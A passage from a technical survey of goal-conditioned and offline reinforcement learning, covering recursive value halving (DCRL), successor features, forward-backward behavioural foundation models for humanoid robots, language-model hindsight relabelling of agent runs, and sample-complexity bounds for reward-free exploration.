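where w is the state halfway along. DCRL divides a run in half repeatedly until it has single steps, which are worth γ. It then learns the values from the shortest pieces to the longest. For an eight-step run with γ = 0.99, the values are 0.990 for one step, 0.980 for two, 0.961 for four and 0.923 for all eight. A run of 1,024 steps needs only ten levels.

The product gives the value of the recorded route, including any detours. For the corridor run with the detour, it would count five steps instead of three. To find shorter routes, a second update takes a goal g from anywhere in the dataset and moves the estimate for the current state toward γⁿ × V(state n steps later, g), with more weight on high targets, as in implicit Q-learning. This is also the update that joins different runs.

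Jeon and Lee compared DCRL with 13 other methods on five very long tasks. SHARSA, a method that chooses intermediate goals, had the best average among the earlier ones. These are success rates in percent:

| Task | DCRL | SHARSA | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, giant maze | 93 | 42 | 79 |
| Puzzle, 20 buttons | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 87 | 55 | 55 |
| Four cubes | 37 | 74 | 74 |
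| Eight cubes | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Average | 64 | 55 | – |

These scores aren't comparable with the 2024 table because they come from datasets of 100 million or a billion transitions instead of 3 to 5 million. But more data alone didn't solve the problem. HIQL, which had led in the giant maze with 12%, reached only 25% with a billion transitions.

The order of learning seems to matter a lot. When Jeon and Lee trained on the longest pieces first, success in the giant maze fell from 93% to 18%. On ten standard tasks, removing the update that joins runs lowered average success from 68% to 45%, and removing the repeated halving lowered it to 39%.

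DCRL assumes a deterministic world, because when outcomes are random, the average of a product generally isn't the product of the averages. It also did worse than SHARSA on the cube tasks. Those tasks are shorter than the giant maze, so length can't be the only difficulty. Even the best offline methods remain weak on some realistic sequences. In CALVIN, a simulated kitchen-like setting with 1,239 recorded runs, DCRL completed four tasks in a row 8% of the time, and the best method with intermediate goals did so 3% of the time.

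### Rescoring the data and training again

Suppose someone wants to use logged data to train a robot to move fast, stay upright and use little energy. No single state counts as success, but the learner can still compute the new reward for every stored transition, replace the old rewards, and run an ordinary offline algorithm.

OGBench has 410 tasks of this kind. Each has a fixed test goal, and the reward for each stored state is minus the number of subtasks left. In the 24-button puzzle, for example, a state with five buttons in the wrong position has a reward of −5. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) uses 50 of these tasks with eight training runs each, so evaluating one method takes 400 runs. Training a goal-conditioned agent for OGBench typically took two to five hours on one graphics processor. If training for a single reward takes about as long, training for ten new rewards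 would take 20 to 50 hours of computation but no robot time.

Whether this works depends on the reward as well as the data. In *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026), the paper's own method learned four different arrangements of two cubes from one dataset, with success rates of 97%, 82%, 93% and 25%. The ordinary version of implicit Q-learning reached 27%, 1%, 0% and 0%. (The new method's figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which flatters them.)

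Data from undirected exploration suit rescoring because they were not collected for one particular reward, but they are harder to learn from. In OGBench's medium-sized ant maze, HIQL reached a 96% success rate when trained on purposeful runs but only 37% when trained on random exploration, although the exploration dataset had five times as many transitions. The section on data savings covers the theoretical question of how much exploration is enough to serve every possible reward.

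### Successor features: scoring a policy without retraining

For some families of rewards, the learner can do most of the work before anyone names one. Suppose the reward for a state is a weighted sum of features, φ(s)·w, where φ(s) is a list of measurements and w says how much each one counts. The value of a policy is then

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ·φ(sₜ₊₁)·w] = E[Σ γᵗ·φ(sₜ₊₁)]·w = ψ(s, a)·w

The weights don't change during a run, so we can take them outside the sum. The remaining sum, ψ, contains the expected discounted total of each feature. These totals are called *successor features*, and they depend on the policy but not on the reward. The learner can estimate them from stored transitions in the same way as a value function, with φ in place of the reward.

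A delivery robot might have two features, which equal 1 when it is in the kitchen and in the office, respectively. Its current policy has ψ = (2, 0.5), so it spends more time in the kitchen. If the owner wants it in the kitchen and out of the office, w = (1, −1) and the policy is worth 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If the owner only wants it in the office, w = (0, 1) and the policy is worth 0.5.

The second score, 0.5, is what the robot would earn if it kept behaving as before and visited the office only occasionally. It isn't necessarily the best the robot can do, because changing w changes only how the behaviour is scored.

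Storing several policies helps. Suppose a second policy has ψ = (0.2, 3):

| Task | w | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, not office | (1, −1) | 1.5 | −2.8 |
| Office | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Either room | (1, 1) | 2.5 | 3.2 |

The robot can calculate these scores at every step and take the action with the highest score under any stored policy. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) describes this technique, usually called *generalised policy improvement*. For the task in the last row, the robot starts by following policy 2, but it can switch if it passes the kitchen and policy 1 scores higher there. With accurate estimates, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best stored policy and can be better, but it may still be far from the best possible policy. If neither stored policy ever goes near the garage, the scores are little help in getting there.

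The reward must also be a weighted sum of the features. Suppose the features are "in the kitchen" and "light on", and the owner wants a reward of 1 only when both hold. Either condition alone should give 0, so both weights must be 0, but then both together also give 0. The designer would have to add a third feature for the combination and estimate ψ again.

### Forward-backward representations: selecting a policy for a new reward

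Forward-backward (FB) representations learn the features and a family of policies together. They start from the *successor measure* M(s′ | s, a), the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ after taking action a in state s. If this number is two for the hall and one for the office, a reward of 1 in the hall and 3 in the office gives the policy a value of 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. An agent that knows M can therefore compute its policy's value for any reward that depends on the state.

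A full table of M has as many entries as Kaelbling's table of goals, and every policy needs its own. FB therefore approximates each entry with two short lists of numbers:

M(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a)·B(s′) × ρ(s′)

The *forward* embedding F describes where an action leads, the *backward* embedding B describes the state reached, and ρ(s′) is that state's share of the dataset. With 50 numbers per list, a world with 1,000 states and four actions needs 250,000 numbers for F and B together, instead of four million. Putting the approximation into the value formula gives

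Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a)·z, where z = Σ ρ(s′)·B(s′)·r(s′)

The task vector z is simply the average of reward times backward embedding over the stored states. Suppose the dataset contains these three:

| Stored state | B | Reward | Reward × B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | (2, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Hall | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| Office | (0, 2) | 3 | (0, 6) |

The average of the last column is z = (0.33, 2.33). If F is (1.5, 0.2) for turning left and (0.3, 1.2) for turning right, left is worth 0.97 and right is worth 2.90, so the robot turns right without any new training.

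So far this only scores one policy, as successor features do. To cover many policies, FB makes z an input to both F and the policy. During training, the learner draws many values of z and trains each policy π_z to choose the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z, while F learns to predict where π_z would go. The search for good policies therefore happens during training, and a new reward is used only to select one of them. For a goal state g, z = B(g).

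The update for F and B has the same two parts as δ-DQN's, so lucky outcomes aren't overrepresented.

Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* that FB could in theory find the best policy for every reward if the embeddings were unlimited in length and the data covered everything. With short embeddings, z captures only the part of the reward that B can express. When coverage is poor, the policies tend to collapse into a few similar ones that do badly on the tasks people care about.

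### Humanoid control

A *behavioural foundation model* is an agent that trains without rewards and can then immediately produce a policy for any of a wide range of them. Tirinzoni and colleagues built one called Meta Motivo for a simulated human body with 69 action dimensions. To keep FB from using its capacity on useless movements, they added a bonus for moving like the people in 29 hours of motion-capture recordings. The model interacted with the simulator for 30 million steps during training, so it is offline only in the sense that it doesn't do so again to learn a new reward.

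They tested it on 45 rewards, for behaviours such as jumping or moving forward, and compared it with TD3, an actor-critic method that they trained from scratch for each reward. They also tested a planner that had access to the exact simulator:

| Method | Average return | Work for each new reward |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 249.7 | A full training run |
| Planning with the exact simulator | 178.5 | At least 30 minutes per 10-second episode |
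| Meta Motivo | 151.7 | 12 seconds, including the episode |

Meta Motivo reached 61% of TD3's score on average across the rewards, and a larger version reached 72%. Part of the gap comes from what the rewards measure. Fifty human judges found that the two methods completed the reward tasks about equally often, and they rated Meta Motivo's movements as more human-like in 83% of comparisons.

The success rate for reaching a requested pose was 48%, compared with 98% for TD3 trained on that pose alone. But TD3 trained on all poses together reached only 44%, so much of this gap may come from learning many goals in one network. The larger model reached 66%. Training for a single behaviour is probably better for someone who needs it for a long time, while a model like this is more useful to someone who tries out a new reward every few minutes.

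Tirinzoni and colleagues trained an offline version of FB on all 30 million of the model's transitions, for as long as the model was trained, and it did much worse. The offline version's policy update stayed close to the recorded actions to limit overestimation. Because it lacked the bonus for human-like movement, the test doesn't show how much of the drop in performance came from being unable to act.

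*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) applied the approach to a physical robot, the 29-joint Unitree G1. The model trained in thousands of parallel simulations with varying friction, masses and sensor noise, and learned to act from a history of the robot's own sensor readings. The same network could then follow motions, reach poses and maximise rewards on the real robot. Making the model robust lowered its scores on the reward tasks. In simulation, an idealised version with perfect information and fixed physics scored 299, while the deployable version scored 222, and 207 in a different simulator. These figures compare versions of one model, so they don't show how far it falls short of a model trained for a single task.

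When the selected policy isn't good enough, Li and colleagues keep the networks fixed and search for a better z. They start from the calculated vector, test nearby vectors in the simulator, and move toward the ones that score well. This takes a few episodes of new interaction instead of a full training run.

Both models have information only about the robot's body. The backward embedding B in BFM-Zero receives joint positions, speeds and similar measurements, so it can't express a reward for moving a cube, opening a door or pressing with a certain force, as *Latent Jacobian Steer* (2026) points out. If two stored states have the same posture but the door is open in only one of them, B is the same for both. The formula still returns a task vector, but that vector can only favour postures that happened to occur when the door was open. Storing the door's position with each state doesn't help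 unless B also receives it, which requires retraining.

*P-BFM* (2026) learns the task vectors without reference to terrain and trains a separate policy that perceives the ground and adapts each of the robot's movements to it, including on uneven ground. A reward still selects only what the body should do, not what should happen to the objects around it.

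## Goals stated in words

Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch a ball that isn't blue, and the robot picks up a small red key. To relabel this run, the learner needs a sentence that describes what the robot did. "Pick up the small red key", "pick up a key" and "pick up something red" would all be correct, but the learner can't use a formula to copy any of them from the state, the way hindsight experience replay copies a box's position.

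Cideron, Seurin and colleagues (2019), in *HIGhER*, trained a network to write an instruction that matched an agent's final state. The agent had to fetch an object in a simulated room, following instructions that named the object's size, shade, colour and type. The network learned from successful runs, each of which paired a final state with an instruction it satisfied. After 1,000 successes, the network began to label failed runs with new instructions. The learner then recomputed each failed run's rewards under its new instruction and trained a Q-network as usual. Plain Q-learning succeeded about 10% of the time. With the generated labels, the agent did nearly as well as one whose labels came from a program that always gave correct instructions.

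This method needs many successes before it can use any failures. A pretrained language model doesn't need them, because it can already read a log of a run and describe what happened. Describing a run should be easier than carrying out the task, since the run is over and the model doesn't have to predict anything.

A system can use the new instruction in several ways. It can recompute the reward and continue with reinforcement learning, which is reward recomputation in the strict sense. It can also imitate the run by training the policy to repeat the recorded actions when it receives the new instruction. Or it can leave the policy's parameters unchanged and add a description of the run to the text that the agent reads before its next task.

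### One household run, two instructions

ALFWorld is a text-based simulation of household tasks. The agent types commands, such as taking a mug from a countertop, and reads what happened. Suppose its instruction is to put a hot apple in the fridge, and it does the following:

| Step | Action | Counts for "put a clean apple on the dining table" | Counts for "put two apples on the dining table" |
|---|---|---|---|
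| 1 | Go to the countertop | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Take apple 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Go to the sink | Yes | No |
| 4 | Clean apple 1 | Yes | No |
| 5 | Go to the dining table | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | Put apple 1 on the table | Yes, goal achieved | Yes |
| 7 | Go to a drawer | – | No |
| 8 | Go to the countertop | – | Yes |
| 9 | Take apple 2 | – | Yes |
| 10 | Go to the dining table | – | Yes |
| 11 | Put apple 2 on the table | – | Yes, goal achieved |

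The agent never heated an apple, so the run failed. But its first six steps show how to put a clean apple on the table, and the whole run shows how to put two apples there, with detours to the sink and a drawer.

### Hindsight supervised learning

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Spinning Straw into Gold*, automate this kind of labelling with a method called hindsight supervised learning (HSL). They first train the agent to imitate expert demonstrations. Their program then repeats these steps:

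1. Draw 18 instructions from the training set and let the agent attempt each one.
2. Give each run to a larger language model, which tracks where the agent is and what it is holding, and lists every goal the agent achieved. The prompt describes the six kinds of goal that ALFWorld allows.
3. For each achieved goal, cut the run at the step that completed it, and have the larger model mark each action as relevant or irrelevant to that goal.
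4. Add the results to a buffer that holds the 100 most recent relabelled demonstrations.
5. Train the agent on a mixture of relabelled and expert demonstrations.

The larger model also relabels successful runs, since the agent may have achieved other goals on the way.

For a relabelled run of T steps with the new instruction I′, training minimises

−(1/T) · Σₜ zₜ · log π(aₜ | history, I′)

where zₜ is 1 for a relevant action and 0 for an irrelevant one. This is imitation. The zeros and ones determine which actions the agent copies, and the learner computes no reward or value.

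An irrelevant action remains in the history that the agent reads, even though the agent doesn't learn to repeat it. In the two-apple demonstration, the agent learns to go to the table if it is at the sink with an apple, but it doesn't learn to visit the sink.

Easy goals turn up more often than hard ones, so the learner doesn't sample all demonstrations equally. It gives each one the weight

w = (n/T)^0.8 × n

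where n is the number of relevant actions. The first factor favours efficient runs, and the second favours goals that take more steps. The clean-apple demonstration has a weight of 6.0, and the two-apple demonstration has (8/11)^0.8 × 8 = 6.2. The run also achieved the easier goal of putting any apple on the table, with four relevant actions out of six. Its weight is 2.9, so the learner samples it about half as often.

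Li and colleagues used an agent with 1 billion parameters and a relabelling model with 70 billion. These are success rates in rooms that were absent from training:

| Training | 800 expert demonstrations | All demonstrations (over 3,200) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert demonstrations only | 55.2% | 78.4% |
| With HSL | 83.6% | 97.8% |
| HSL without masking irrelevant actions | 58.2% | 90.3% |
| HSL without reweighting | 80.0% | 93.3% |
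| Relabelling only failed runs, with only their final goal | 67.9% | 70.2% |

HSL did better with less than a quarter of the demonstrations than ordinary imitation did with all of them. It also improved results when combined with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one response to another, in this case expert demonstrations to the agent's own failures. HSL and DPO together reached 92.5% with 800 demonstrations, compared with 82.8% for DPO alone with the full set.

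Masking mattered most when there were few demonstrations. An agent with little training wanders back and forth, and without masking it learns to imitate the wandering. Relabelling only failures did worse than no relabelling when the agent had all the demonstrations. Li and colleagues point out that a well-trained agent rarely fails, which leaves little to relabel.

HSL reduces the need for expert demonstrations, but the agent still has to act during training. Relabelling also adds computation, taking 62 of the roughly 98 seconds per training step. The relabelling model could not have replaced the agent, because it succeeded only 21% of the time when it acted in the same rooms.

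The gains were smaller on a Minecraft crafting benchmark (from 70.0% to 75.1%) and on a simulated shopping site (from 63.8 to 67.0 points out of 100). On the shopping site, a run ends with a single purchase, so it can achieve only one goal.

### Turning failures into training data or memory

HSL collects new runs throughout training, while *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels existing logs of failed runs. For example, an agent looking for a supplier below a certain price might compare seven and find that the cheapest is just above the limit. The agent has failed, but the run is a good demonstration of how to compare suppliers.

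AgentHER first discards runs with serious errors, such as invented observations. A language model lists what each remaining run achieved, and another call writes a request that the run would satisfy. A different language model then checks the request. AgentHER pairs each unchanged run with its new request and uses the pairs as demonstrations to imitate and as data for DPO, which teaches the model that the run fits the new request better than the original request. AgentHER doesn't recompute a reward for reinforcement learning.

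Ding tested AgentHER on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The training data contained 3,000 failed and 500 successful runs by GPT-3.5. A model with 7 billion parameters solved 17.8% of new tasks after training on the successes and 26.5% after training with AgentHER. It solved 20.4% when the failed runs were paired with random requests instead. Matching the request to the run seems to account for about 6 of the 9 percentage points gained, and the rest may come from having more data.

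The agents in this study were weak by current standards, and the method may help less as agents improve. Ding repeated the process twice with new failures from the improved model, which added 1.4 points and then 0.3. The share of failures that the pipeline could relabel also fell, from 71.5% to 66.0%.

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) presents ECHO, a system that changes the steps of a run as well as its goal. After each run, the language model lists goals that the agent might have been able to achieve and writes a short plan for each. In one run, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star on the way, so ECHO wrote a plan for finding and picking up the star. ECHO adds such plans to the agent's prompt for later tasks, without recomputing a reward or changing the model's parameters.

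This gives up an advantage of relabelling, that the recorded actions really happened. The agent never picked up the star, so the plan is a prediction. To check such predictions, Hu and colleagues had the agent try to follow 40 of its plans. It reached the goal 34 times. In four of the failures the agent departed from the plan, and in the other two the plan contained an impossible step.

In ten small grid worlds, ECHO earned 80% more reward than an agent without memory and 42% more than the next best method. In a simulated office where the agent had to ask colleagues for information, ECHO sent about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the agent without memory, but a simpler method that writes general notes after each run gave more accurate answers.

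If ECHO writes two plans for the same goal, it keeps the shorter one. This could preserve a plan that is short because it leaves out a necessary step. Hu and colleagues say this is very rare, because the model can decline to propose a goal. (Their printed pseudocode saves a plan only if there is already an older one for the same goal, so an implementer has to add a rule for the first plan.)

Ding also converted ECHO's rewritten runs into training data and got 21.6% on WebArena, compared with AgentHER's 26.5%. This suggests that recorded steps are safer than rewritten ones for training, but Hu and colleagues designed ECHO for prompts, so the comparison doesn't test ECHO as they intended it to be used.

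### Keeping the reward and the value function

*SAC-GLAM* (Gaven, Romac and colleagues, 2024) recomputes rewards in the strict sense. Its agent is an actor-critic learner whose actor is a pretrained language model. The actor scores each available action by how likely the action's words are to follow a prompt that contains the observation and the goal. The critic, a small network on top of the language model, estimates Q for the same prompt and one action.

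The test environment is a text game with goals such as growing a mouse and then a rose. A simulated partner describes the goals the agent reached by accident. The learner relabels the relevant transitions with these goals and assigns a reward of 1 for completing the goal and 0 otherwise. Half of each training batch consists of relabelled transitions.

The actor starts with useful knowledge, but the critic starts with random estimates that could ruin the actor, so Gaven and colleagues train only the critic at first. Over 400,000 steps, their method needed less experience to learn than a similar agent trained with PPO, and relabelling increased the advantage. However, the partner is part of the simulator and has access to what happened, so this experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with labels from a language model.

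Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Instruction-Following Policies through Open-Ended Instruction Relabeling with Large Language Models*, use a language model for the labels and a second model for the rewards. The language model reads a run from Craftax-Classic and suggests instructions it may have been following. The second model turns each instruction, and a description of each step, into lists of numbers. A step completes an instruction if the two lists are similar enough:

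cosine similarity(step, instruction) > δ

The learner applies Q-learning to these computed successes. It learned to carry out about ten of the game's 22 standard instructions at least some of the time, while Q-learning with the game's true rewards but no relabelling learned fewer than four.

The reward for some goals stated in words can be calculated exactly. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) replaces the target in a failed arithmetic problem with the result the model reached. For instance, if the task is to combine some numbers to make 24 and the model correctly combines them to make 21, it has solved the same problem with a target of 21. A program can check the arithmetic, so the new label doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

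### Robots that take commands in words

A *vision-language-action model* receives camera images and a command in words, and outputs robot movements. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds relabelling to GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several attempts at the same command. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt fails, all the results are zero and the robot learns nothing.

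Suppose a robot fails four times to put a green container in a bowl, but puts some tape in the bowl on its first attempt. The method, Learning from Hindsight (LfH), then proceeds as follows:

1. Pick one failed attempt at random and show its video to a vision-language model, with a list of the objects in the scene.
2. Ask the model for an instruction that describes what the robot did. It must answer "Nothing" if the gripper didn't touch anything.
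3. Ask the model whether each attempt in the group carried out the new instruction. Success earns 1, failure 0 and an unclear result 0.5.
4. Apply GRPO to these rewards, in addition to the usual update for the original command.

If the scores for "put the tape in the bowl" are 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, GRPO converts them to advantages of about 1.5, −0.9, 0.3 and −0.9. The robot can then learn from all four attempts. Scoring the whole group also keeps failures in the data, which limits the bias toward lucky outcomes.

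The policy chose its actions for a different command, so the update needs a correction. Multiplying the probability ratios over all earlier steps, as Rauber and colleagues did, gave a median weight of about 0.000000000002. LfH uses only the ratio for the current step:

π(aₜ | oₜ, new instruction) / π_old(aₜ | oₜ, original command)

Here oₜ is the observation and π_old is the policy that made the attempt. The median ratio was 0.94. This correction is biased because it ignores how changing the command affects earlier steps, but training was much more stable.

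Xu and colleagues tested LfH on 40 simulated tasks whose commands differed from those in the robot's demonstrations. On average, it reached GRPO's final level after 6 training steps instead of about 30. At 64 attempts per step, this means 384 attempts instead of about 1,920, though one of the four groups of tasks used 512 per step. They measured each task's improvement relative to its initial success rate, so tasks that started near zero have a large influence on the average. A rise from 1% to 5% counts as a gain of 4, whereas a rise from 40% to 80% counts as 1.

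On a physical robot arm, LfH raised success at putting the green container in the bowl from 0% to 56% in 160 attempts, while GRPO reached 22%. For both methods, a person judged whether the arm had carried out the original command. Each method had only one training run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

Recomputing rewards also did better than imitation in one simulated comparison. After 20 training steps on one group of tasks, LfH succeeded 29.1% of the time, GRPO 22.8%, and an adapted method that imitated relabelled runs 1.5%. HSL did succeed with imitation, but Li and colleagues kept expert demonstrations in the training mixture throughout.

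### Wrong labels, vague labels and accidental goals

These studies measured the quality of their labels in different ways:

| Study | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cideron and colleagues | Compare the generated instruction with the correct one | 78% accurate by the end of training |
| Li and colleagues | Check a random sample by hand | 180 of 200 correct |
| Ding | Majority vote of three human judges on WebArena labels | 97.1% of 137 accepted labels valid |
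| Hu and colleagues | Have the agent follow the rewritten plan | 34 of 40 reached the goal |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and standards differ. Checking only accepted labels can also miss useful runs that the system threw away. Ding's judges checked rejected labels too and found that 38.7% were valid.

One of the wrong labels in Li and colleagues' sample was "put a cool tomato in fridge". The agent had used the fridge to cool the tomato but was still holding it at the end, so the model had labeled a partly completed task as complete.

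Some labelling errors do little damage. Cideron and colleagues tested this by randomly changing words in correct labels. When each of the four attributes had a 50% chance of being wrong, only about 6% of labels were entirely correct (0.5⁴), yet the agent performed 80% as well as with perfect labels. A label with the wrong colour can still teach the agent to approach an object of the right size and type. This tolerance may not extend to other tasks. In Ding's experiments, removing the confidence filter raised the share of invalid labels from 2.9% to 15% and lowered the success rate from 26.5% to 22.3%.

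Having a different model check each label may help. When one model judged Ding's WebArena labels, 94.1% of those accepted were valid (10 errors in 169). When a second model also had to agree, 97.1% were valid (4 errors in 137), but the difference could be due to chance. LfH uses the same model to write instructions and to score them, so the model may repeat its own mistakes. For instance, it described a robot handling a wine bottle as pouring the contents into a bowl.

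Xu and colleagues tested how much the labels mattered by shuffling the new instructions between groups while keeping the runs and rewards fixed. The robot's success rate at closing a microwave fell from 94% to 0%. Removing the options to answer "Nothing" or "unsure" also slowed learning.

A vague instruction such as "move an object" may be true of every run. This does little harm in GRPO, because equal rewards cancel out. But an imitation learner would learn to respond to it with many unrelated movements. Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with a low similarity threshold δ, which sped up early learning but held the agent back later because it rewarded partly completed tasks.

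A system can also give doubtful labels less weight instead of rejecting them. In *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) have a vision-language model describe the whole route that an agent took through a building. The agent then imitates the route, with a weight that depends on how well the description matches the camera images. The matching score compares the description with the average image and checks whether the landmarks it mentions appear somewhere along the route. Neither part depends on the order of the images, so the score can expose an invented object more easily than a wrong direction. A description of a walk from the kitchen to the bedroom would get the same score if the images were reversed.

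In Li and colleagues' relabelled data, putting one object somewhere was about twice as common as putting two there, although the two kinds of goal were about equally common in the expert data. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabelled data, because the agent rarely did it by chance. With 800 expert demonstrations, the agent completed all of the tasks that involved placing one object but only 55% of the lamp tasks. Reweighting can't supply examples of something the agent has never done, so for such goals the designer needs more demonstrations or has to make the agent practise them.

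An accurate label can also describe something that nobody wants. If a robot knocks a vase off a table, "knock the vase off the table" is an accurate label, and imitation would teach the robot to do it on request. Li and colleagues suggest scoring how useful each goal reached by accident is and filtering out harmful ones before training.

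## How much data reuse saves, and how to measure it

Scoring an old run for another goal takes computation but no robot time. If the owner only wants to know how well one fixed policy performs on many goals, a short calculation gives the number of runs saved by reusing old ones.

### Scoring one policy for a thousand goals

Suppose the ball-pushing robot repeats the same policy, and every run earns between 0 and 1 for a given goal. The owner wants to know the policy's mean reward to within ε = 0.1, and accepts a chance of δ = 5% that the estimate is further off. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent measurements, limits the chance that the average of N runs is off by ε or more:

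Pr(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for N gives N = ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). Here that is ln(40)/0.02 = 184.4, so 185 runs are enough.

Now the owner scores the same runs for M goals and wants all M estimates to be right at once. The chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is at most 2M·exp(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

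N = ln(2M/δ)/(2ε²)

The number of goals appears only inside the logarithm, so it adds very little:

| Goals | Runs, if all goals share them | Runs, if each goal has its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 185 | 185 |
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 530 | 530,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 876 | 876 million |

Because the goals share runs, their errors are related, and an unlucky set of runs can spoil many estimates together. The formula still holds, since adding up the chances of error doesn't require the errors to be independent. But the list of goals must not depend on the runs. If the owner finds an odd run and makes its result a new goal, the guarantee doesn't cover that goal. A long list requires little extra data, so it makes sense to include a fine grid of possible targets from the start.

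The calculation leaves out the harder half of the problem, which is finding a policy that achieves the new goal. After 530 runs of a policy that pushes the ball right, the owner knows very precisely how bad that policy is at pushing left, but still has no policy that pushes left.

Testing more policies helps up to a point. With 100 policies and 1,000 goals, there are 100,000 estimates, which require 761 runs per policy, or 76,100 in total. For each goal, the owner can then pick the policy with the best average. Its true mean is within 0.2 of the best of the hundred, because two estimates can each be off by 0.1. But all hundred may be bad at the goal, and there are far too many possible policies to test them all. With four actions and only 20 states, there are about a trillion ways to assign an action to each state. An agent that has to find good policies for later goals needs to learn how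 actions affect the world, which is the same for every policy.

### Exploring before anyone names a reward

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies how much an agent has to explore before it can plan well for any reward. In the first phase, the agent acts without seeing rewards. In the second, it receives a reward function and, without acting again, must find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible. Each of the H steps in a run earns a reward between 0 and 1, so returns range from 0 to H.

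Their algorithm works as follows:

1. For every state and time step, invent a reward that pays 1 for being in that state at that time, and train policies to earn it.
2. Collect runs with a random mixture of these policies, taking random actions on arrival.
3. Count how often each action led from each state to each next state, and use the counts as estimated probabilities.
4. When someone names a reward, compute the best policy for the estimated world.

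The agent can ignore rewards in states that are nearly impossible to reach. If even the policy most likely to reach a state gets there only once in a million runs, the reward there hardly affects any policy's expected return.

With S states and A actions, the algorithm needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² runs, ignoring logarithms and smaller terms. Jin and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs at least on the order of H²S²A/ε². A reward known in advance requires only about H²SA/ε², so being ready for any reward takes at least about S times as many runs.

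To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose an action takes the agent from a hall to one of 100 rooms, each with a probability of about 1%. If the agent knows the reward, it needs only one number for this action, the average reward that follows. If someone may later reward any set of rooms, the agent needs good estimates of all 100 probabilities. The proof uses a world with many such halls, where the later reward can lead the agent to any of them.

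This left a gap between the two bounds in how the amount of data needed grows with H. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) closed the gap for worlds whose dynamics may change from step to step. Ridel and Cohen proved that the minimum is on the order of H³S²A/ε², which an algorithm from 2021 already achieves. The corresponding figure for one known reward is H³SA/ε².

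For 1,000 states, four actions, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the formulas give 400 million runs for one known reward and 400 billion for any reward. The formulas describe the worst case and omit constant factors, so they can't reliably predict how much robot time is needed, but they do allow a rough comparison. In the worst case, exploring for every possible reward takes about as many runs as learning 1,000 rewards separately, so it saves runs only if someone needs more than about 1,000 rewards.

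An agent needs much less data when the list of rewards is fixed. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020) showed in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent can explore once for N tasks using an amount of data that grows with log N, whereas learning the tasks separately takes N times as much data as learning one. The Hoeffding calculation gave the same logarithm, but here the agent ends up with a good policy for each task. They also proved that the logarithm is unavoidable when the agent sees only noisy samples of each reward.

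*Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2023) goes further. If the list of rewards isn't enormous, its method needs only on the order of H³SA/ε² runs, the same as for one known reward, provided ε is below 1/(HSA)³, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the example. Above that threshold, a second term in the bound, H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, is larger than the first. Ridel and Cohen's new algorithm raises the threshold to 1/(HS), or 0.0001. At ε = 0.1 their second term is still a thousand times the first, so the guarantee at that accuracy is no better than the one for arbitrary rewards.

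Goals of the form "reach this state" also make a fixed list, with at most S entries. Tarbouriech, Domingues and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration*, consider all the states that an agent can reach from its starting point within L steps on average. Their agent learns near-shortest routes to all of them in about L³SA/ε² steps, which is close to the minimum. It always practises the goal it is least sure about among those that seem to be within L steps. The agent must be able to return to the start at any time, because without such a reset the number of steps grows exponentially in some worlds. The guarantee covers only goals within about L steps of the start.

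### Why relabelling can help with a single goal

These algorithms explore deliberately, and most estimate a table of transition probabilities. Hindsight experience replay does neither, so the results don't explain why it works. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2024) analysed relabelling itself in *How Does Goal Relabeling Improve Sample Efficiency?*, for the case where only one goal matters.

Their example works like a combination lock. The agent sets a row of dials, each to 1 or 2, and a light comes on for each dial that is right. It earns a reward only if all the lights are on. With 20 dials there are about a million combinations. A learner that uses only the reward for opening the lock rules out one combination per failure, so it may need hundreds of thousands of attempts. A learner that also scores the run for other patterns of lights can find the combination after one attempt.

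Take a lock with two dials whose correct combination is (2, 1), and suppose the agent tries (2, 2). The first light comes on and the second stays off. Each possible combination makes a prediction about this attempt:

| Possible combination | Predicted lights | Predicted reward for "both on" | Predicted reward for "only the first on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | off, off | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | off, on | 0 | 0 |
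| (2, 1) | on, off | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | on, on | 1 | 0 |
| What happened | on, off | 0 | 1 |

The reward for the real goal contradicts only (2, 2). The reward for "only the first on" contradicts everything except the correct combination.

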